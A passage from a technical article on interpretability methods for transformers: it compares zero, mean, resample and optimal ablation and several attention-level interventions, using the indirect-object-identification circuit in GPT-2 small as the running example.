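\text{resample:}\quad & \tilde a = a(x'), \quad x' \sim R \text{ drawn independently of } x \\
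\text{optimal:}\quad & \tilde a = \arg\min_{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M_c(x)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

$R$ is a reference set of prompts and $D$ is the set of prompts for the task. $M(x)$ is the model's normal output distribution, and $M_c(x)$ is its output when the component always returns the constant $c$. (Some papers also use "resample ablation" for noising with a matched corrupted prompt. Here it means an unrelated prompt.)

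A toy head shows what each substitute removes. Suppose the head outputs a single number, 5 plus a signal that is +1 when the answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John". Each name is the answer to half the prompts, so the head outputs 6 on one half and 4 on the other. The later layers have adapted to the constant, so they subtract 5 and multiply the result by 3. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is then 3 or −3.

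| Substitute | Value inserted | "Mary" minus "John" afterwards | Average KL divergence from the normal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −15 on every prompt | 7.31 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 on every prompt | 0.50 |
| Resample | 4 or 6 at random | −3 or 3 at random | 1.36 |
| Optimal | 5 | 0 on every prompt | 0.50 |

Zeroing removes both the constant and the signal. The later layers still subtract 5, so the model strongly favors "John" on every prompt. Mean ablation removes only the signal, so the model favors neither name, as expected without this information. Resampling keeps the constant but inserts the signal from another prompt, and that signal is wrong half the time.

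The logit difference between the right and wrong names, averaged over all prompts, is zero for every substitute in the table. After zeroing, for example, it is −15 on "Mary" prompts and +15 on "John" prompts, which cancel. An experimenter who looks only at the average would miss a fifteenfold difference in KL divergence between zeroing and mean ablation.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) applies the same decomposition to real attention heads, splitting each output into a reference mean and the current prompt's deviation from it. In a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, mean ablation barely distinguished one group of heads from another, so the paper zeroes the heads in its experiments. It treats a large drop only as evidence that the model depends on the heads when they are removed completely.

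In the toy example the best constant equals the mean, because the later layers respond linearly and the two answers are equally common. If the response were nonlinear, the best constant could differ from the mean. For example, if the logit difference rose steeply between 4 and 4.5 and then levelled off, inserting 5 would have nearly the same effect as inserting 6, and the supposedly neutral mean would favour "Mary".

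### Which prompts to average

Mean ablation removes what varies across the reference prompts and keeps what they share. Wang and colleagues used it to separate the choice of name from the rest of the computation. They found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a fixed bias, as the later layers do in the toy example.

"Interpretability in the Wild" averages activations over pABC prompts, in which no name repeats. Every ordinary IOI sentence contains a repeated name, so any part of a duplicate-token head's output that signals a repetition is constant across those sentences, and their mean would preserve it. The pABC mean still carries the information that there is a name at a given position, but not that the same name appeared earlier in the sentence.

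Wang and colleagues also averaged separately within each sentence template. The tenth token may be a verb in one template and a conjunction in another, and averaging over both would blur the grammatical information they wanted to keep. In Li and Janson's terms, this is a partial ablation because the inserted value depends on the prompt's template, whereas a total ablation inserts a value independent of the prompt.

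The number of prompts also matters. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports that the original study used about seven pABC prompts per template and that the circuit's faithfulness score rises with a larger set. Li and Janson note that if one prompt is longer than all the others, the mean at its last position is its own activation, so inserting the mean removes nothing. They therefore pool all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. They also leave the padding token at the start of every prompt untouched, since it carries no information about the prompt and heads may attend to it when no other token is relevant.

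### The off-distribution objection

The toy head outputs only 4 or 6, so the later layers never received 0 or 5 in training. Their response to those values may reveal little about how they normally work. Resampling inserts a real output, but combines it with activations from a different prompt. Li and Janson call the damage from missing information "deletion" and the damage from misleading information "spoofing". Spoofing can make the model treat one prompt as another, or give later layers contradictory information that they never learned to handle.

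Defenders of mean ablation reply that keeping the constant part limits this damage and isolates the task. According to Miller and colleagues, the choice depends on what the experimenter wants to explain. Zero ablation suits an experimenter who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who takes that behavior as given and studies what determines which name the model outputs.

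Whether a connection appears necessary can depend on what replaces its value. One example is a two-layer transformer that the program Tracr compiled from explicit code, so the correct mechanism is known. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, contributes only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resampling its value from another input leaves that information intact, so the connection appears unnecessary. Zeroing the value removes the information, so the connection appears essential. Both results are correct, and whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether finding the positions counts as part of the task.

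Li and Janson argue instead that the activations inside a network nearly determine one another, so changing almost any one of them produces a combination that never occurs naturally. Ruling out such combinations would rule out nearly every intervention, including patching from a matched prompt. In their view, an unnatural value matters only if the later layers process it differently from a natural one. A natural value can also mislead, as the resampled 4 does on a "Mary" prompt.

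### The constant that does the least damage

Optimal ablation is meant to measure how well the model could do on this task without any information from the component. If two constants both remove all the information and one causes more damage, the lost information cannot explain the extra damage. Li and Janson therefore search for the constant that causes the least damage.

The average loss with this constant is a lower bound on the loss under any total ablation. Let $g(c)$ be the average loss when the component always returns $c$, so $g(a^*)$ is the minimum. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can give a lower loss. Resampling, like any method that inserts random values independent of the prompt, has an expected loss equal to the average of $g(c)$ over those values, which cannot be smaller than $g(a^*)$. The bound holds for the loss and the prompts used to choose the constant. It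 may not hold for the logit difference, for new prompts, or for Wang and colleagues' template means, which vary with the prompt.

There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, with the model's weights fixed. In the single-component experiments they train one constant for each token position. For attention heads they train the 64-dimensional vector before the output matrix, which limits the constant to directions the head can write to. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives a recipe of up to 1,000 steps with 20 prompts each, stopping early if the loss on held-out prompts does not improve for 150 steps.

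Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLP layers on IOI. They measured the damage by KL divergence and compared the results with those from noising with a matched pABC prompt.

| Substitute | Average damage | Optimal damage as a share of this damage (median component) | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
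| Mean over IOI prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over pABC prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Matched pABC prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing, and two thirds of the damage from inserting the mean, could be avoided while still removing the same information. Zeroing also ranks the components quite differently from matched prompts. The ranking from optimal constants agrees best with the one from matched prompts, but this doesn't show that either ranking is correct. These two methods cause similar damage for the median component, but matched prompts cause more than eight times as much on average, so the gap must come mainly from components with large effects.

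The two means give almost the same results here, but this does not necessarily undermine Wang and colleagues' case for pABC, which concerned information about repetition. Only a few heads carry that information, so an average over 156 components can hide it. KL divergence also picks up changes unrelated to the choice of name.

Li and Janson also tried optimal constants in place of Gaussian noise when locating factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They corrupted the subject of a sentence, then restored five neighbouring attention layers at the last token. With optimal constants, the best window (layers 30 to 34) recovered 42.6% of the probability of the right answer, compared with a peak of 20.2% with noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average with optimal constants and 7.0% with noise. Optimal constants separated the layers more sharply, though the correct location is unknown.

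In optimal ablation, the trained constant might activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task, which would make a component look less important than it is. Li and Janson accept this risk but think that a model is unlikely to have many spare mechanisms for a complex task. Some components may also have no neutral value, because every possible output conveys specific information to the later layers. Finally, the constant can capture whatever the prompts have in common. If 90% of the answers in a data set were "yes", a constant that pushed towards "yes" would hide much of a component's contribution. IOI avoids this by varying the names.

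### When unnatural activations do harm

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examine when off-distribution activations invalidate a conclusion. They consider a deviation harmless for many purposes if it doesn't change the result of the later computation. For example, if a later layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, a deviation $v$ with $Wv = 0$ has no effect on the result, because $W(h+v) = Wh$. The same deviation could still matter for a claim about individual products inside the multiplication, so whether it is harmless depends on the claim.

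A deviation does harm when it activates part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues give a small example with four inputs and three units, each of which passes on only positive values. One unit adds the first two inputs and subtracts the other two. Its total is zero or negative on every natural input, so it never activates. To turn an input of class B into class A, they add the difference between the class averages. One patched input becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), although the fourth input is naturally always 0 or 1. The inactive unit now computes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, and the network outputs "A". An experimenter would take this as confirmation, even though the unit responsible plays no part in normal runs. Moving the patched vector to the nearest point in the natural range of class A removes the effect.

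With the same weights, zero and mean ablation give different results. The third input equals 1 on every natural input, so it carries no information about the class, and replacing it with its mean changes nothing. Replacing it with zero, however, makes the silent unit fire on both class-A inputs, raising their scores from 0.25 and 0.5 to 1.25 and 1.5.

An unnatural activation may also have no visible effect in one context but change the answer in another. In an extended version of the example, a patched input keeps its class while a context variable is below 0.75 and switches to a third class above that. Natural inputs keep their class even when the variable is 1. Testing every context is impossible, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the patched activations are from natural ones and repeating the intervention in varied contexts.

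Their evidence from real models shows that such deviations are common, but not how often they mislead. They found deviations with three methods: adding the difference between class means, inserting reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder (a second network that re-expresses activations as a few active features), and exchanging learned subspaces between prompts. They did not test zero or mean ablation of attention heads, and their examples of harm are artificial. For methods that learn the intervention, they add a training penalty that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty reduced the deviation without loss of accuracy. They have no general test for whether a deviation is harmful.

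### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In several recent models, zero and mean ablation give nearly the same results. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most involved in a grammatical task and compared the drops in accuracy across tasks. The results of the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but only at 0.541 in GPT-2. The units' means were close to zero in the models with high correlations and often far from zero in GPT-2. Zero ablation is therefore a poor substitute for mean ablation in the GPT-2 family, which includes GPT-2 small, the standard model for IOI.

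*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar agreement for the five most important heads for mathematical word problems in Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing them lowered the score by 40.6%, and replacing them with their means lowered it by 36.3%. Even in GPT-2 small, a sufficiently dominant component can rank first with any method. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked 24 groups of components on factual recall, and the first MLP layer came first with swaps, means and zeros.

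Zeroing can also make a set of components look better than it is, because it removes contributions that oppose the set's output. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, estimated that across 18 models, contributions against the predicted token add up to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. In a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, eight chosen components were enough to produce a prediction with everything else at that position zeroed, while eight random components never were. The chosen eight clearly matter, but zeroing the others also removed whatever opposed them. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) raises the same possibility for heads in Llama models, along with the possibility that some heads are redundant.

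Some findings disappear when the substitute changes. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits did slightly better on the range of inputs they came from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model with resampling but in none with means, and it vanished with zeros. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations rather than from real specialisation. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that gradient-based search methods that do well with substitutes from another prompt do much worse with zeros.

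### Choosing a substitute

A matched prompt is the most precise tool for studying the choice between two names in IOI, and Heimersheim and Nanda add that it usually disturbs the model less than zeros or means do. Without a matched prompt, the mean over pABC sentences is a sensible default. Zeroing tests more broadly whether the model needs anything at all from a component, including a constant bias. It helps to run both, because if a head matters under zeroing but not under the mean, later layers probably depend on its constant output.

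Optimal constants work well for ranking many components on text that has no natural counterpart, if the experimenter has the resources to train the constants and tests them on new prompts. Resampling is useful when a mean would fall between two natural states, as 5 does in the toy example. However, it needs many draws per prompt, and its results include the damage from inserting another prompt's information.

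Simple checks often reveal a bad substitute. Ablating random components of the same size should do much less damage than ablating the chosen ones. In the study of grammatical units, mean ablation lowered accuracy by 7.88% for the chosen units and 5.82% for random ones, so most of the drop was not specific to the chosen units. On IOI, if the scores of both names drop together, that suggests general damage, and a strong preference for the same name on every prompt suggests that the substitute carries a signal. If the model gets better at the task after a large ablation, the experimenter may have removed opposing heads. If the mean changes noticeably when the experimenter adds more reference prompts, it still contains traces of particular names.

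## Interventions on the attention between two tokens

To test whether a head's output at END depends on information from "Mary", an experimenter has to change only the "Mary" term in the sum that makes up that output. Patching or ablating the whole output changes every term at once, so it does not show which earlier word mattered.

Let $i$ be the position that reads and $j$ the position it reads from, so that information flows from $j$ to $i$. For the connection from IO to END, $i$ is the final "to" and $j$ is "Mary". Write $v_k = W_V x_k$ for the value at position $k$. Before the output matrix, one head at position $i$ computes

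$$z_i = \sum_{k \le i} A_{ik}\, v_k$$

For example, a head whose values are single numbers might attend to three positions with weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and values 5, −1 and 2. Its output would be 0.6 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.2, most of which comes from the first position.

### Removing or scaling one source

The "zero pattern" intervention sets the weight $A_{ij}$ to zero after the softmax. The output becomes $z_i - A_{ij}v_j$, which in the example is 3.2 − 3 = 0.2. The other two weights stay at 0.2, so the weights add up to 0.4 instead of 1.

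Masking acts earlier, on the score that goes into the softmax. Setting the score for $j$ to $-\infty$ gives $j$ a weight of zero, and the softmax then divides the remaining weight among the other positions, in the same proportions as before:

$$z_i^{\text{mask}} = \frac{z_i - A_{ij}v_j}{1 - A_{ij}}$$

In the example, the other two weights each rise from 0.2 to 0.5, and the output is 0.5. GPT-2 uses the same kind of mask to stop every position from attending to later ones.

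Value zeroing keeps the attention weights unchanged and replaces $v_j$ with a vector of zeros. The product $A_{ij}v_j$ is then zero, as with the zero pattern, so the output at $i$ is again 0.2. Changing $A_{ij}$ directly affects only the output at $i$, but all positions after $j$ use the same $v_j$. Zeroing it therefore removes $j$'s contribution to all their outputs, unless the experimenter applies the change only while computing the output at $i$.

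An experimenter can also multiply $A_{ij}$ by a factor $\alpha$. The zero pattern is the case $\alpha = 0$, and halving the weight gives 1.7. Trying several factors shows whether the answer changes steadily or only once most of the weight is gone. Factors above 1 need more caution because they can give results that no attention pattern could produce. For example, doubling the weight gives 6.2, which is larger than any of the three values.

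"Crop" hides every position up to and including $j$ from $i$. Cropping up to the first "John" therefore also hides "When", "Mary" and "and" from END. The effect of "John" alone is then the difference between cropping up to "John" and cropping up to the word before it, which can differ from the effect of hiding "John" while "Mary" stays visible. The experimenter can also run a second copy of the prompt without the prefix and use the keys and values of the remaining words from that run, so that those words cannot pass on the prefix's content. In GPT-2, the remaining words must keep their original position numbers, because their position vectors would otherwise change too.

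### Inserting a key and a value from another prompt

All these edits remove or rescale a source. The "corruption" intervention instead makes $i$ read position $j$ as it would be in a different prompt, for example one with three unrelated names. For each head, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the key and value at every position.
2. In the clean run, replace the key at $j$ with the saved one and keep all other keys. Do the same with the values.
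3. Compute the attention weights of position $i$ again, from its clean query and the mixed set of keys.
4. Sum the mixed values with the new weights, and use the result as the head's output at $i$. Leave the head's output at every other position unchanged.

Written out, with $q_i$ for the query and a prime for the mixed keys and values, the new output is

$$z_i' = \sum_{k \le i} A'_{ik}\, v'_k, \qquad A'_{ik} = \mathrm{softmax}_{k \le i}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k'_k}{\sqrt{64}}\right)$$

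Step 4 confines the edit to one pair of positions. Without it, every position after $j$ would read the corrupted key and value.

If the corrupted prompt changes the first value in the example from 5 to 1 but leaves its key unchanged, the output is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.8. If the new key also matches the query less well, the weights change too. If the first token's score falls by $\ln 3$, its weight falls by a factor of three relative to the others, so all three weights become 1/3 and the output is about 0.67.

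| Edit to the first position | Weights | Values | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 5, −1, 2 | 3.2 |
| Zero pattern | 0, 0.2, 0.2 | 5, −1, 2 | 0.2 |
| Value zeroing | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0, −1, 2 | 0.2 |
| Masking | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 5, −1, 2 | 0.5 |
| Halving the weight | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 5, −1, 2 | 1.7 |
| Corruption, same key | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1, −1, 2 | 0.8 |
| Corruption, weaker key | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1, −1, 2 | 0.67 |

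Replacing the key matters for heads that work by matching tokens. A duplicate-token head at the second "John" attends to the first "John" because the query at the second matches the key at the first, and it then passes on mostly position information. If an experimenter replaced only the value at the first "John" with the value from a prompt that has "Sarah" in that position, the head would still find its match and read nearly the same position information. If the experimenter also replaced the key, the match should fail. For the name movers, the value matters more because it contains the name they copy. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) separates these cases by treating each link between two positions as three edges, for the value and key at the source and the query at the reading position, and estimating the effect of patching each one.

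Like all patching, the corruption intervention can only find information that differs between the two prompts. Each position in GPT-2 attends only to itself and earlier positions, so if the prompts first differ at "Mary", the keys and values at the earlier token "When" are identical in both runs. The measured effect of every connection out of "When" is therefore exactly zero, whatever the model uses that position for. The zero pattern and masking interventions can detect these connections, but their measured effects also include any general damage the interventions cause.

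### Masking or zeroing the weight

The two ways of cutting a connection can give different results when a head puts most of its weight on one position. Masking a weight of 0.05 increases the others by about 5%, which hardly matters, but masking a weight of 0.6 multiplies them by 2.5.

Masking keeps the output within the head's normal range because the weights still add up to one, so the result is an average of the remaining values. With the zero pattern, the output can fall outside that range. Suppose we add 10 to all three values in the example, making them 15, 9 and 12. The clean output is 13.2. Masking lowers it by 2.7 to 10.5, the same drop as before, but the zero pattern lowers it by 9 to 4.2, which is below the smallest value. Two thirds of that drop comes from the added constant, which carries no information about the first position. Zero ablation of a whole head has the same weakness.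 GPT-2 adds a fixed bias to every value vector. Software can move this bias outside the sum before the experiment so that zeroing leaves it intact, but anything else the values have in common remains a problem.

The objection to masking is that it not only stops END from attending to "Mary" but also increases its attention to all other positions. If a name mover gives "Mary" 0.59 of its weight, masking multiplies the weight on each other position by 2.4, including the first "John". The head may then raise the score of "John", and the measured effect of losing "Mary" would include that rise. For this reason, some experimenters consider masking less principled than zeroing the weight after the softmax, which leaves the other terms of the sum unchanged.

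The formulas make the difference clearer. Masking changes the output by

$$z_i^{\text{mask}} - z_i = \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - A_{ij}}\,(z_i - v_j)$$

so it has no effect when $v_j$ equals the head's overall output, however large the weight. A source that contributes the same as the others together counts as unnecessary. The zero pattern changes the output by $-A_{ij}v_j$ and counts that same source as important. Masking therefore suits the question whether a head could do without a position, and the zero pattern suits the question how much that position contributed.

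When a head's weight is concentrated on one source, it makes sense to run both interventions and check which positions received the freed weight. If a matched prompt exists, the corruption intervention avoids much of the problem, because it inserts a natural value and keeps the total weight at one. The first token is an exception because it can attend only to itself. Masking that connection leaves the softmax with no positions, so its result is undefined.

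### Attention knockout

Masking is the more common choice in published work, mainly through attention knockout, a method from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). They studied how a model completes sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", where some tokens name the subject ("Beats Music") and the rest express the relation ("is owned by"). To see when information from each group reaches the final position, they set the attention scores from the final position to that group to $-\infty$, in all heads of several neighbouring layers, and measured the change in the probability of the answer. They used about 1,200 sentences for each of two models, masking 9 of the 48 layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and 5 of the 28 in GPT-J.

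Hiding the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability by up to 60%. Hiding the other tokens reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops at earlier layers, so information about the relation seems to reach the final position before information about the subject. The order was the same whether the subject came first or last in the sentence. In GPT-2 XL, hiding all but one of the subject's tokens typically reduced the probability by 50% to 100% if the last token was among those hidden, and usually left it unchanged if the last token was the one left visible. This fits the one-way direction of attention, since only the last token of a name can attend to the whole name.

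The size of the effects is less certain than their order. Hiding the first token of the prompt lowered the probability considerably, whatever the token was. With that token left visible, the largest drop from hiding the subject was 40% rather than 60%. In GPT-J, the drop from hiding the relation over layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. Geva and colleagues attribute the first token's effect to a positional bias in GPT-like models. They did not test whether masking itself contributes, but it may, since heads often put spare attention weight on the first token and have to put it elsewhere when that token is hidden. The first token of the IOI prompt is "When", so a large effect from hiding it should be interpreted with the same caution.

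### Value zeroing as a score for one layer

Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) introduced value zeroing in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* for the narrower purpose of measuring how much each token contributes to another within a single layer. They set $v_j$ to zero in all heads of the layer, compute the layer's output at $i$, and take the cosine distance (which compares the directions of two vectors) between this output and the normal one. This score includes the effects of the MLP, the normalisation and the token's own residual stream, so it covers more of the layer than the attention weights do. It also covers more than the token-to-token score in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022), which includes the attention block but not the MLP.

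They leave the keys and queries alone for a reason similar to the objection to masking. Deleting a token from the layer's input changes its key and query, and therefore the attention pattern, so the comparison no longer concerns the pattern the model originally used. Geva and colleagues write that value zeroing effectively blocks attention in the same way as their knockout. Both methods remove the hidden token's contribution, but the rest of the sum can differ, as the outputs of 0.2 and 0.5 in the example show.

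Mohebbi and colleagues tested the value zeroing score on sentences where one word determines the grammar, such as "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", in which "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". They used BERT, a model that reads in both directions and fills in the masked word. Value zeroing identified the decisive word better than the other layer-by-layer scores that measure mixing between tokens, while raw attention weights did worse than random numbers. They also blanked out each word in the input and compared the change in the answer with the scores, combined over all layers. Value zeroing correlated best with these changes, but still weakly. Its rank correlation was 0.26 for the original BERT and 0.31 after further training on the task, against −0.10 and −0.07 for raw attention.

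The cosine distance also doesn't measure whether the model's answer depends on the information that moved between the tokens. To measure that, an experimenter would zero the value for one attending token, let the forward pass continue and record the logit difference.

### One head, one layer or all of them

The definitions above describe an edit to one head, but an experimenter can make the same edit in every head of every layer at once. Testing every pair of tokens in the IOI prompt then takes 91 runs, while testing each pair in each head separately takes 13,104.

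Editing all heads together prevents one head from replacing another that reads the same information. If an experimenter cuts the connection from "Mary" to END only in head 9.9, heads 9.6 and 10.0 can still copy the name. Cutting the connection in every head stops all three, along with the negative name movers, but does not show which heads used it.

The experiment is also no longer a simple edit to one sum. A change in the first layer alters the residual stream at $i$, which changes the queries computed there from the next layer on. Position $i$ may then attend differently to other positions, including those the experimenter left alone. With the corruption intervention, the keys and values at $j$ come from an unedited corrupted run, while the queries at $i$ come from a run the edit has already changed. Small deviations can build up over twelve layers, and early tokens are especially vulnerable.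 The third token, "and", can attend only to "When", "Mary" and itself, so losing one of them removes a large part of its heads' input.

Limiting the edit to one layer causes less disturbance but misses information that moves in other layers. When Geva and colleagues hid the relation in one layer of GPT-2 XL at a time, they saw no significant change. Hiding it across a window of several layers had a clear effect, and wider windows gave larger drops. They note that information may also have crossed in an earlier layer. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, uses centred windows to stop information from bypassing a single blocked layer through the residual stream.

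The window's position matters as well as its width. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* zeroes the stored keys and values of certain trigger tokens, starting with the last layers and gradually adding earlier ones. Hiding the triggers only in late layers had no effect, because the model had already written their information into the residual stream. The signal weakened gradually as the edit extended back to layer 17. Unlike masking, zeroing a key gives a score of 0 rather than $-\infty$, so the position still takes a share of the attention weight. For IOI, the known circuit implies that cutting IO to END should matter mainly from layer 9 on, where the name movers are, while cutting S1 to S2 should matter in the first few layers.

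Even an edit in every layer removes only the direct path from $j$ to $i$, and information can still pass through other tokens. For example, "gave" can attend to the second "John", and END can attend to "gave". *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) notes this limit in its own experiment, which stops the answer position of a vision-language model from attending to the question. Tokens between the question and the answer can still attend to the question, so the measured effect is only what direct attention adds to the information that arrives through them. A small effect therefore doesn't mean that the information in $j$ is unimportant to $i$.

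When relays matter, experimenters can cut a different set of connections. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) hides the image either from the tokens of the current question or from the tokens of the answer, which separates two routes by which the image could influence the reply. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) cuts all connections between positions in Gemma-2 2B except a chosen set, and keeps each position's connection to itself. If the model still does the task, the remaining connections are enough, and no hidden relay can account for the result.

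### Checking what a cut connection means

A drop in score after a knockout shows that the model does worse without a connection, but not necessarily that it normally uses the information passing through it. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) names this as a limitation of knockouts and adds patching from a counterfactual input. The corruption intervention addresses the same limitation for a single pair of tokens. If replacing what END reads at "Mary" with another name lowers the score of "Mary", general damage to the model is a much less likely explanation than after a knockout.

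Controls help when no matched prompt is available. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) cuts the attention from the name of a group to an item associated with it, in a few selected heads. It repeats the cut for a group without that association, and also in the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The first control tests whether the effect depends on that pair of tokens, and the second tests whether it depends on those heads. On IOI, an experimenter could compare hiding "Mary" from END with hiding "store", preferably in heads that give the two words similar weight.

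The choice of prompts can also obscure a result. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026) applies knockouts mainly to examples that the model solves reliably, because a change to an already wrong answer is hard to interpret. Restricting IOI in this way would exclude few prompts, since GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the other one almost every time.

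## Token-to-token results on GPT-2 small and on longer prompts

In the summer of 2023, two participants in ARENA, a training programme for AI safety research, tested these interventions against the known IOI circuit. For every pair of tokens in one IOI sentence, they measured how much the logit difference changed when they interfered with what one token reads from the other. They completed the work in a week and say it lacks formal rigour. The archive of the online forum LessWrong (2023) lists their write-up under 15 August with no comments. The original idea came from Variengien, who had also helped to describe the IOI circuit, so the test is not fully independent of the description it was checked against.

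### Ten arrows from one sentence

The sentence was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". For each pair of positions, the researchers made the same edit in every attention head, ran the rest of the model, and recorded the new logit difference. They then drew the ten largest changes as an information-flow graph, with tokens as nodes and connections as arrows. A green arrow marks a connection that helps, because the logit difference falls without it, and a red arrow marks one that hurts.

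With the zero pattern, the ten arrows were these:

| Connection | In the sentence | In the known circuit? | Explanation proposed by the project's authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 to S1+1 | first "John" to "went" | yes | previous-token heads |
| S1+1 to S2 | "went" to second "John" | yes | induction heads |
| S2 to END | second "John" to "to" | yes | S-inhibition heads |
| IO to END | "Mary" to "to" | yes | name movers |
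| S1 to END | first "John" to "to" | no | a name mover copies the wrong name |
| "gave" to END | "gave" to "to" | no | "gave" prepares a similar prediction, or damage |
| "When" to "and" | as named | no | damage |
| IO to "and" | "Mary" to "and" | no | damage |
| "and" to S1 | "and" to first "John" | no | damage |
| "and" to S2 | "and" to second "John" | no | damage |

So the graph contains four of the five expected connections. The missing one, from S1 to S2, had a positive effect of only 0.1. If that figure is in logits, it is about 3% of the average logit difference on ordinary IOI sentences.

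Finding four of the five expected connections is far better than chance, since ten pairs picked at random from the 91 would include at least four of them only about once in 2,700 tries. But someone who knew only that IO, S1, S1+1, S2 and END are the positions that matter could get all five by connecting every pair of those positions, which also takes ten arrows. The graph is better at finding the important positions than at telling real connections from false ones, since six of its ten arrows are not among the expected five.

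The second route, through "went", can't fully explain why S1 to S2 is so weak, because both links of that route made the top ten even though the direct route from S1 to S2 stayed open. The induction route may matter more on this sentence. Results from patching single heads also suggest this: Zhang and Nanda detected induction head 5.5 under every corruption of S2 they tried, but duplicate-token head 3.0 only under some kinds of noise. Neither experiment cuts both routes together, which would show how much the duplicate-token heads could do alone.

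### Names from another prompt

For the corruption intervention, the authors used "When Felix and Sarah went to the store, Diego gave a book to", which has the same number of tokens and no repeated name. They say the resulting graph matches their expectations, and they don't report any expected connection as missing. None of the odd arrows around "and" appeared. They conclude that the corruption intervention comes closer to the known circuit than the zero pattern does, and they take the absence of the odd arrows as a sign that the zero pattern had damaged the model.

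This inference fails for the arrow from "When" to "and" because the two prompts first differ at "Mary". All 13 connections out of "When" therefore have an effect of exactly zero under this intervention, whether or not the model depends on them.

The arrows from "and" to the two "John"s are a better test, because "and" comes after the first changed name and can carry information about it. Their absence suggests that little information about *which* name came first passes through "and". It doesn't rule out that "and" carries information both prompts share, such as that one name came before it and another is due after it. The circuit uses information about the order of the names, so a real route through "and" is possible, but nobody has shown one on this sentence.

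The corruption intervention also had an advantage in matching the published circuit, because its second prompt is of the same kind as the pABC prompts used to find most of that circuit. The agreement supports the correctness of the implementation, but it is weaker evidence that the corruption graph describes the model more accurately.

In the corruption graph, each name has a green arrow to itself. These arrows appear because attention lets every position read its own key and value, and the edit changes those too. At "Mary", the heads then read "Felix" from their own position while the residual stream still contains the vector for "Mary", so the position ends up with a mixture. The authors call these arrows expected when they present the graph, but later list them among the arrows that damage may have caused. The first description seems right. The arrows are a real causal effect, but they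 don't show a transfer from one token to another, and they take up places in a top ten that could have gone to other connections. Anyone interested in flow between tokens can leave self-connections out of the ranking.

### A wrong name and a possible relay

Two findings appeared under every intervention the authors tried. One is the red arrow from S1 to END, meaning the model does better when the final "to" can't read the first "John". The authors suggest that a name mover copies "John" along with "Mary". This fits what is known about the heads, since the name movers put only part of their attention on "Mary" and some backup name movers read S1. Any head that reads S1 and copies the name there will raise the score of "John" a little.

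General damage is an unlikely cause of this arrow. Damage should make the model worse at telling the names apart and so lower the logit difference, but here the difference rises. It is probably also unfair to count S1 to END as a false positive, because the five expected connections include only those that help with the answer, which excludes harmful ones.

The paper presents the red arrows as an advantage over automated circuit discovery, which it says concentrates on components that help. The advantage comes more from the signed measure than from the graph, since Zhang and Nanda also found both negative name movers by patching single heads and measuring the logit difference.

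The other recurring finding is that the zero pattern gives an arrow from "gave" to END, while corruption gives an arrow into "gave" but none out of it. The paper offers two explanations. The model may already work out the recipient at "gave", since "Mary" would be a reasonable word after "John gave" as well as after "gave a book to", and END may then reuse the result. Or "gave" may pick up information from S2, the second "John", which comes directly before it, and pass it on to END, bypassing the direct connection from S2 to END.

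A detour from S2 to END through "gave" needs an arrow into "gave" and an arrow out of it. Each graph shows only one of the two, so the detour is still a guess, though the missing arrows may have ranked just outside the top ten. Cutting more connections in the same sentence could test it. If "gave" only relays information from S2, cutting both links of the detour should do no more harm than cutting one. If the detour can stand in for the direct connection, cutting S2 to END and "gave" to END together should do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

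### Arrows out of the first token

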